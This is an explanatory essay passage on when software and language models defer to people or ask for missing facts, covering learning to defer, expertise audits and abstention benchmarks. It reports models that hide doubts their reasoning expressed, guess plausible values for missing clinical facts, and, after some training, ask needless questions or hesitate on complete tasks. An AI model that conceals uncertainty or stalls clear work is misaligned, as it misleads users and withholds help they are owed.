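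Surveys such as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, where the model abstains because it learned from few or no similar cases. Novelty rejection would be useful if a hospital's children's ward started using a model trained on adults. But unusual inputs are hard to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular detectors measure either the model's uncertainty or the input's distance from the training data in the model's internal representation, neither of which is the same as whether the input is unusual. For example, a model can be uncertain about an ordinary X-ray that is hard to read, and confident about an image unlike any it was trained on. Larger models and more data did not solve the problem.

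When software does identify unusual cases, telling people about them seems to help. In experiments reported in *Warnings and Endorsements*, combining warnings with endorsements reduced the gap between people's predictions and the best possible ones by 49%. But even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss the broken leg, because the professor's age and occupation are still ordinary after his accident.

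A simpler method is to check for blank fields. This would flag the case in which an Australian assessor skipped a memory test, but not a fact that the form's designers never thought to ask about. It can also miss a field that was filled in wrongly. In Allegheny County the database returned zeros in place of missing values, and in Arkansas somebody recorded the amputee's foot problems as "none".

### Learning from cases where people do better

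Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, however good or bad the person who receives it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, which also considers how well that person is likely to do. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would refer these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

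Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the objective in a general form. The designer looks for a model h and a deferral rule r that make this average cost as small as possible:

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓₑₓₚ(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the inputs, y the true outcome, h(x) the model's answer and m the expert's answer. The rule r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the model answers. Each 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so every case incurs either the model's loss ℓ or the expert's loss ℓₑₓₚ, which can include a penalty for using the expert's time. E is the average over all cases. If all mistakes carry the same loss and there is no penalty for using the expert's time, the best rule defers to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to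 be right about people with inputs x.

This formula is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's possible answers. Training rewards the model for the right answer and also for "defer" when the expert was right. They prove that this leads to the best rule in the ideal case. Training the model and the rule together also lets the model concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly.

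Both papers allow the expert to have information that the model lacks, but the deferral rule still uses only the inputs. The official in the first section caught 18 of the 20 broken legs in 1,000 cases. If all 1,000 people had the same inputs, the rule could not separate the broken-leg cases from the others. With only ten needless overrides, the official was right more often than the formula, so the best rule would send all 1,000 cases to the official. The formula was right more often when the official made 100 needless overrides, so the best rule would then send none, and the formula would get all 20 broken-leg cases wrong.

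Learning to defer is therefore useful when outside facts are common in a recognisable group, such as patients whose symptoms a doctor can assess only by examining them. The method needs records of people's past decisions and of what happened afterwards to learn where people do better. A parole board has no such outcomes for the prisoners it kept in prison. Madras and colleagues suggest learning from many decision-makers and applying the result to new ones, but decision-makers differ, and a rule based on the average bail judge would waste what the high-performing judges know. Both papers relied heavily on simulated experts, so they are better evidence that the method works in principle than that it would work in a court.

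Some newer designs control what the expert sees. The method in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also chooses what extra information to give the expert who receives a case. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), a person makes every decision and the system learns what to show them. The same paper describes a 2023 approach by Ma and colleagues that uses similar past cases to estimate how likely the person is to be right about each case. If the person is more likely to be right than the AI, the system withholds the AI's recommendation or shows it only after the person has judged the case independently. This protects a person who knows a decisive fact from being swayed by the AI, but only if the estimate happens to favour that person.

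A designer usually doesn't know what private information the user will have. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* proves that, for systems that choose which inputs to draw to a user's attention, the best choice for a user with no private information also gives the best worst-case result when the private information is unknown. But the proof assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from what the system shows and leaves out. The radiologists who misread the overlap between their own view and the AI's did not meet that assumption.

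### Swapping doctors' decisions between identical patients

Before a hospital designs a system around its doctors' extra knowledge, it should find out whether they have any. Comparing their accuracy with a model's is not enough, because a doctor may know something useful and still make more mistakes overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that avoids this problem:

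1. Pair patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Within each pair, swap the doctors' decisions with a probability of one half.
3. Count the mistakes in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Compare these counts with the number of mistakes the doctors really made.

If the doctors knew nothing relevant beyond the inputs, the shuffled decisions should do about as well as the real ones. The test's starting assumption is Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, meaning that once we know the inputs X, also knowing the doctor's decision Ŷ doesn't help predict the outcome Y.

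The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit, and the Glasgow-Blatchford Score helps by adding up points for blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, fainting and a few other facts. It doesn't include blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within 30 days.

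| Who is admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 55% | 99% | 76% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 60% | 98% | 67% |
| Everyone with a score above 2 | 66% | 97% | 57% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 79% | 73% | 16% |

The score made fewer mistakes than the doctors, who admitted almost everyone as a precaution, but the doctors knew something that the inputs left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions would change the number of mistakes only if the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. This was true of 44 pairs. In 42 of them the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome, so a swap would have added mistakes, and in the other two it would have removed them.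 None of the 1,000 shuffles of decisions within pairs did as well as the real decisions.

This is strong evidence that the doctors had useful information, but it does not show what it was. They may have asked about blood thinners, noticed that a patient looked ill, or read an exact blood result that the score reduces to a few points. Admission could also have affected the outcome, since patients are more likely to get urgent treatment in hospital. The researchers think this was a minor problem because a separate specialist usually decided on the treatment.

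### Groups of patients that a model cannot tell apart

The swap test shows that doctors add something, but not which patients a hospital should ask them about. That is hard to learn by comparing patients with identical inputs, because few patients share the same ones. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) found 669 combinations of inputs in a sample of 2,893 of the same patients, and most combinations had only a handful of patients.

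The researchers therefore formed larger groups. A group S counts as indistinguishable if |Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α for every model f of a chosen type, where α is a small number and Cov is covariance, a measure of how closely two things vary together. No model of that type can then do much to distinguish patients in the group who will have a bad outcome from those who won't. If doctors' decisions still vary with the outcome within the group, the doctors are adding information those models miss. Using decision trees with up to three levels of questions, the researchers reduced the 669 combinations to seven groups, and the doctors still added information within them.

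Using that information proved harder. Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions for another 724 patients reduced the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also considered policies that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the doctor. One policy left the decision to the doctor in only one of the seven groups and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of patients who had a bad outcome and 53.6% of those who did not, compared with 77.0% for the doctors in this sample.

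That is a large reduction in needless admissions, but most of it comes from the score. In the full sample, admitting everyone with a score above 2 gave 97% and 57% without consulting a doctor. The researchers compared all the possible policies on the same 724 patients, which makes the best-performing ones look better than they would on new patients. The policy also falls short of clinical guidelines, under which an automated rule should catch at least 99% of patients who need hospital care.

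Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, used the same idea on 500 chest X-rays. In 148 of them, all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung. Within this group, three radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients without a collapsed lung but missed 7% to 27% of those with one. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no outside facts. They read the same input differently, and a better algorithm might learn to read it as they did.

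### Advisers who change the outcome

The swap test is harder to interpret when people act on what they know. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a programme at Georgia State University in which advisers and an early-warning algorithm helped students stay on course. The advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from 20 types of help, such as correcting a timetable or recommending career counselling. Five types, which made up about two-thirds of all the help given, passed the test. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances that were not in the university's data.

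Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show expertise. An adviser who sends every struggling student to an instructor may know which students are struggling without helping them. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records alone cannot show whether the referrals help. At their threshold, one in twenty useless types of help would pass by chance.

### Knowledge that would change the decision

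Knowledge that improves a prediction may not justify a review, because it may not change the decision. Suppose the parole board releases anyone with a risk below 50%. It would release all 10,000 prisoners with a score of 40%, so learning that a hundred of them are really at 2% would not change any decision. If the limit were 30%, the board would release those hundred only if it learned their true risk.

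Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this into a measure called boundary regret, which is how much worse sticking to the model's decision would be after hearing from the person. Suppose that detaining someone who would not have reoffended is a loss of 3 units and releasing someone who reoffends is a loss of 7. The board should then release people with a risk below 30%. For an ill prisoner with a 2% risk, detention has an expected loss of 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 and release 0.02 × 7 = 0.14, so the boundary regret is 2.80. If the two losses were equal, the board would have released the prisoner without consulting the person, and the boundary regret would be zero. Shah and colleagues prove that the average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the person.

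A test of the measure used five radiologists, five conditions and 500 chest X-rays. When the costs justified acting only above a probability of five in six, 97.4% of the strongest disagreements between model and radiologist had no estimated effect on the best decision. When the cutoff was one half, that share fell to 11.2%. At that cutoff, having a radiologist review a fifth of the cases, chosen by expected boundary regret, produced about 16 more correct decisions per 100 cases than no review. Choosing the cases where the radiologist was expected to add the most information produced nine more, and choosing at random produced eight more.

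A hospital or court with few reviewers should focus on cases where a plausible new fact would change the decision. But the method for selecting these cases must predict from the inputs what the reviewer will say, so it would give all 10,000 prisoners with the same inputs the same priority.

### Asking about decisive facts before showing the score

Recording the decisive fact solves the identical-inputs problem. A parole form could ask, before the score appears, whether the prisoner is terminally ill or has lost the use of his legs. Two prisoners with different answers would no longer have identical inputs. A "yes" could trigger a fixed rule, like Meehl's "stop" items, or send the case to someone with the power to override the score. Asking first also makes the score less likely to influence the answer.

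The closest evidence for such a form comes from *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, which compared asking people for their own forecast with asking only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast because of their private information. A full forecast includes the random errors people make when using facts that the algorithm already handles well. The paper proves that asking for the adjustment therefore gives more accurate predictions, unless people are perfectly consistent, and experiments with students and online workers supported this. The advantage shrinks if people also judge their private information erratically, which is a reason to ask for plain facts, such as whether someone is blind, rather than a general impression.

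Without such a structure, people may combine the two sources badly. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they know anything the algorithm doesn't. Someone who sees Professor X's cast and averages their own 0% with the formula's 84% would predict a 42% chance of a cinema visit. The same habit would also pull the prediction away from a good formula on nights when the professor is healthy.

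Another proposal is to list the information a model lacks. Louisiana's TIGER score, for example, could come with a note that it leaves out everything a prisoner has done in prison to reform. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, with 664 people who predicted house prices. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model lacked three of the facts: the quality of the materials, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. One group got no reminder of this, another got one at the start, and a third got one at the start and again with every house.

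All three groups beat the model, by an average of about $17,500, $15,600 and $20,200 a house respectively. The reminders did not significantly change overall accuracy, but repeated reminders led experienced participants to combine the model's prediction with the missing facts instead of relying more on their own judgement. A single reminder made less experienced participants slightly less accurate, perhaps because it lowered their trust in the model without helping them to correct it.

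These results don't rule out a benefit from reminders in harder jobs. Participants had only eight facts to read, and they practised on 12 houses and saw the true price after each one, so even those without reminders learned to use the missing facts. A child-welfare screener may have hundreds of facts to consider and rarely learns what happened to the family.

A list can also lead people to count the same information twice. The type of heating predicted prices well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because other inputs already contained most of that information. Participants did not make this mistake, but nearly all their practice houses had the same type of heating, so they had little reason to think it mattered. A designer who wants to warn users about double counting needs data on the missing fact, and often nobody has collected any.

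## Language models that are given too little information

A form includes a question about terminal illness only if its designer thought to add one. A large language model can read whatever an assessor typed, identify a missing fact and write a question about it, even if nobody foresaw the case. A fixed score can do none of this because it only combines the values in its input fields.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good assistant has to notice that the weight is missing, ask for it rather than the breed, and withhold the dose until it has the answer. These are separate abilities, since a model can notice that the weight is missing and guess it anyway, or withhold the dose without asking anything useful.

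Even a model with perfect general knowledge can lack facts about the case. It would have to ask for a particular dog's weight, for example, because no reference book contains it. A model that rarely guesses at general facts may still guess the weight.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that had no proper answer. Some of these questions rested on a false premise or concerned things nobody knows. Others lacked a necessary detail, in some cases because the researchers had taken maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed doubt, pointed out the gap or said "I don't know".

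Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions about the unknown but almost never on a set of incomplete medical cases. Llama models with 405 billion parameters were hardly better at abstaining than those with 8 billion. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention did not improve and sometimes got worse.

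The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express them. A likely cause is that developers train these models on problems with a correct answer and reward them for reaching it, never for saying that a problem has no answer.

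Those results come from models from 2024 and early 2025, but the pattern has lasted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared newer reasoning models with their ordinary versions in September 2026. The reasoning versions still had a wider gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, even though they identified missing information early. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores whether a model notices missing information separately from whether it withholds an answer. This is useful because a model that notices missing information needs a different remedy from one that doesn't. Designers could have software search the reasoning for doubts, but when Kirichenko and colleagues counted those doubts as abstentions, they got more false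 alarms.

Changing the instructions or the available options takes fewer resources than retraining. In Kirichenko's tests, a prompt that described when not to answer increased abstention without causing many more needless refusals. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that giving models an explicit option to abstain on medical multiple-choice questions helped far more than using a larger model. But the option alone is not enough. In a test reported in *CLEAR* (2026), models could choose only between one wrong answer and a request for assistance. They asked for assistance 36% of the time, while random choice would have produced 50%.

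### Missing facts that cannot change the answer

A model that abstained whenever anything was missing would rarely be useful, since almost every file has gaps. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which gaps matter. It uses medical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. CHADS₂ gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. Two or more points mean high risk. An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already has two, so a doctor can classify the patient as high risk without knowing whether they have diabetes.

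In general, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the missing facts allow, and let T be the threshold. The answer is settled if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T. Otherwise somebody has to find out more. The researchers tested each model only on scores it had explained correctly, with roughly 30 cases of each kind:

| Model | Right with all facts | Right when the gaps did not matter | Right when the gaps mattered | The same, with a prompt urging caution |
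|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 93% | 57% | 77% |

These results date from February 2026, and all three models now have successors. They clearly show the difference between general and case-specific knowledge, because the models knew the scoring rules and applied them almost perfectly to complete cases. The researchers examined the step-by-step reasoning of all eight models they tested and found that 102 of the 125 errors came from assuming a plausible value for a missing fact. This habit is especially dangerous in a broken-leg case, because the plausible assumption about any rare disease is that the patient doesn't have it.

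Models and prompts that did better when the missing information mattered tended to do worse when it did not. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that urging a model to be cautious mostly makes it hesitate more often, without helping it recognise when it should.

### Choosing the question that matters most

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. For each problem, models picked a question from a list. In a very simple problem, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must say how many are left. The right question is how many eggs she had at first.

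The best models chose correctly in more than 90% of the school maths problems. But o1-preview, one of the strongest models in the test, chose correctly in only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning problems. A conventional program that searched up to ten steps deep got 99.8% and 94%. The researchers then scored each model only on the problems it could solve when given the missing fact. Planning scores generally rose, to 54% at best, while logic scores barely changed. So even when a model could solve a logic or planning problem with all the facts, it often failed to recognise which fact was missing.

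These tests ran from June 2024 to March 2025, and current models would probably score much higher. The tests are easier than practice in one respect, because the list always contains the right choice.

*MediQ* (2024) removed that help. A simulated patient gives part of a medical history, and the model decides whether to ask for more or make a diagnosis. GPT-4 and Llama-3 struggled to gather the information they needed, and simply telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. When *MedClarify* (2026) hid one kind of information at a time, such as symptoms or laboratory results, a model's diagnoses became less accurate.

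*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, October 2026) gave three newer models a further choice. It used 50 synthetic patients and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each record. At each stage the model could diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or refer the case to a clinician, without knowing whether anything was missing. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with the full record, Qwen 3.8 asked for another fact half the time, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

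Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked good questions by comparing the fact it requested with one drawn at random from the same record. Qwen diagnosed 44% of cases correctly with the fact it chose and 38% with the random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was also somewhat more willing to offer a diagnosis with its own choice (68% compared with 57%), though that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

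### How often newer models ask

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. One hid what the person wanted done, and the other also removed details. The results, published in November 2026, show how rarely the models asked anything before answering:

| Model | Asked when the purpose was vague | Asked when purpose and details were vague |
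|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Models may ask more questions when their software gives them an explicit way to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

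A low rate of asking for missing information isn't always a fault. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes between models that ask, models that state an assumption and continue, and models that show no sign of noticing a gap. Someone who wants a laptop recommendation may prefer a stated assumption to three questions. But if a model writes "assuming her condition is stable" in a care assessment, the statement is useful only if someone reads it and knows that it's false.

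Results from medical benchmarks are less clear. OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, has models continue 5,000 conversations and scores their replies against doctors' criteria. One of the benchmark's seven themes tests whether a model detects missing clinical details and asks for them (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models at the time still did this unreliably.

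Most scores published in 2026 combine asking for missing information with everything else being graded. In November 2026, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gave scores of 41 out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 for Claude Opus 5 on the 1,000 hardest conversations, after adjusting for reply length. In August 2026, *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 610 mental-health conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.610, slightly below the older GPT-5.5 at 0.624. Neither result shows how often a model asks for the information it needs.

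OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that doctors who reviewed 3,500 responses found fewer failures to seek context in GPT-5.5 Instant than in older models or in replies written by other doctors. OpenAI gives no rate for these failures. The comparison with doctors may overstate the model's advantage, since doctors who normally question patients in person may not think to do so in writing.

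### Do the documents contain enough?

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model. *Sufficient Context* (2024) describes a check for them. One model judges whether the documents contain enough to infer the answer, and another sorts the responses into correct answers, abstentions and errors. A designer can then tell whether the search missed the right document or the model had it and still failed to answer correctly.

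A care agency could run the same check on a person's file, but whether the file is sufficient depends on the question. It may contain enough information to calculate today's funding level but far too little to predict what help the person will need in three months.

### Training models to ask

Telling a model to ask more questions makes it ask them indiscriminately. With this instruction, Qwen3.5-27B responded with a question to 47% of the vaguest requests in Zhang's test, up from 2%, but also to 43% of the complete ones. Training can do better because it can reward the model based on what its questions reveal.

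Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed details from exam questions and listed what they had removed. During training, a small model lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that addressed nothing on the list. It gained 0.8 for a question about some of the missing details and 1 for a question about all of them. Its accuracy on incomplete exam questions rose from 33% to 62%. The share of its answers that it gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%.

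The training also had drawbacks. On a separate set of clear tasks, the model had always answered directly before the training, but afterward it did so only 62.5% of the time. All the published rates for these tasks are multiples of one eighth, so the set probably contained only eight tasks. In 46% of false-premise cases, a second version, trained to correct false premises, kept asking questions after it had everything it needed.

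Zhang and colleagues seem to have largely avoided this problem. They mapped possible conversations in advance and compared several questions at each point. Each question that revealed something earned a reward for the missing facts it revealed immediately, plus the average value of the conversations that could follow. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in response to 91% of the vaguest requests and 5% of the complete ones. The skill transferred less well to ambiguous factual questions from another test, where the model asked 16% of the time, up from 1% before training.

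*CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asks for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly judges whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Methods with similar asking rates could differ substantially in that judgement, so an asking rate alone doesn't show whether an agent asks in the right cases, just as an override rate alone doesn't show whether people override in the right ones.

Models may need very little training to abstain more often. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a model on a single problem about a payphone, with the sentence that gave the initial rate removed. The model then abstained more often on other unanswerable problems. The improvement disappeared when the model was trained on the complete problem instead, so the missing fact, rather than the topic or wording, evidently caused it.

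### A mild form and an alarming note

Suppose an assessor visits a woman of 71. Her answers to the fixed questions suggest mild needs, since she walks and dresses without help and needs some help with shopping. From these answers, the Australian algorithm places her at level 3 of eight funding levels. The assessor also writes in free-text notes, which the algorithm does not read, that a neurologist diagnosed her with motor neurone disease ten weeks ago and that she can no longer cook with her right hand.

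A language model that reads both should first check that the diagnosis is hers, not her brother's, and that no later note rules it out. It should then compare the note with the purpose of the funding level, which is to pay for her care over the coming months. The fixed answers describe what she can do today. The most important missing fact is how fast she is losing abilities, because a rapid decline would make level 3 too low within weeks.

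The model could also ask whether she has steps at her front door, which would help with her care plan but is much less urgent. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also distinguishes essential questions from useful ones, and no number of useful questions can make up for a missing essential one.

A useful flag would read:

> Level 3 may soon be too low. The notes read: "Motor neurone disease, diagnosed ten weeks ago. Can no longer cook with right hand." The fixed answers do not show how fast her condition is changing. Please ask her or her family today which other daily tasks she has become unable to do since the diagnosis. Send their answer to the clinical reviewer, who should decide within two working days whether to raise the level. Start level 3 services in the meantime.

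The flag quotes the note so staff can check whether the model misread it. It includes one question the family can answer, and it states who should act and by when. A message such as "Low confidence, human review recommended" would leave the assessor to work this out.

The flag should go first to the assessor, who knows the woman and can phone her the same day. It should then go to a clinician with the power to change the level. Under Australia's current rules, neither the assessor nor the delegate has that power, so even a perfect flag could lead only to corrected answers or a new assessment. The review process that the government plans to open in January 2027 might be a suitable place to send it. A copy in the decision letter would also let her family see the reason for concern and ask for a review.

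The assistant should wait for the dog's weight before suggesting a dose of the medicine, because a wrong dose could do immediate harm. But the woman would be left without help if the agency refused to set any funding level, so it should pay for level 3 at once and mark that level as provisional.

### The price of questions and flags

Every question takes time, and a complex assessment can already last three hours. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, separates questions the user can answer from those the user probably can't and those whose answers are already in the request. A care agency could classify its model's questions in the same way and remove the kinds that waste time. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model that is good at drawing out information can collect personal details it doesn't need.

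Referrals can be needless too. When Yang and Wu allowed Qwen only to diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask or refer, it avoided 14 of the wrong diagnoses but no longer made 43 of the correct ones. Asking or referring may have been safer in some of those 43 cases, but the study had no standard for judging that.

Flagging rare facts also produces many false alarms. Suppose that in 50 of 10,000 assessments, the notes record a fast-moving disease that the fixed answers miss. A model that catches 45 of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will produce about 345 flags, of which only 13% are correct. Assessors could soon dismiss the flags as doctors dismiss drug warnings. The agency could reduce the number by flagging a case only when some possible answer, even an unlikely one, would change the funding level, which is the test in *ClinDet-Bench*.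 It should also record what staff found after each flag, so that it can correct the model before they stop reading the flags.

None of this helps if nobody wrote the decisive fact down. If the woman hid her diagnosis, or the assessor forgot to type it, her file might look the same as a file for someone with mild needs. Asking everyone an open question, such as "What has become harder in the past three months?", would uncover some of these facts without anyone having to foresee the disease.

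The tests probably make getting missing facts by asking look easier than it is. Zhang's simulated users reveal a hidden fact whenever the model asks a matching question, but real people forget, feel embarrassed or don't realise that something matters. For example, a woman may say that nothing has changed while the assessor watches her struggle to lift a cup.
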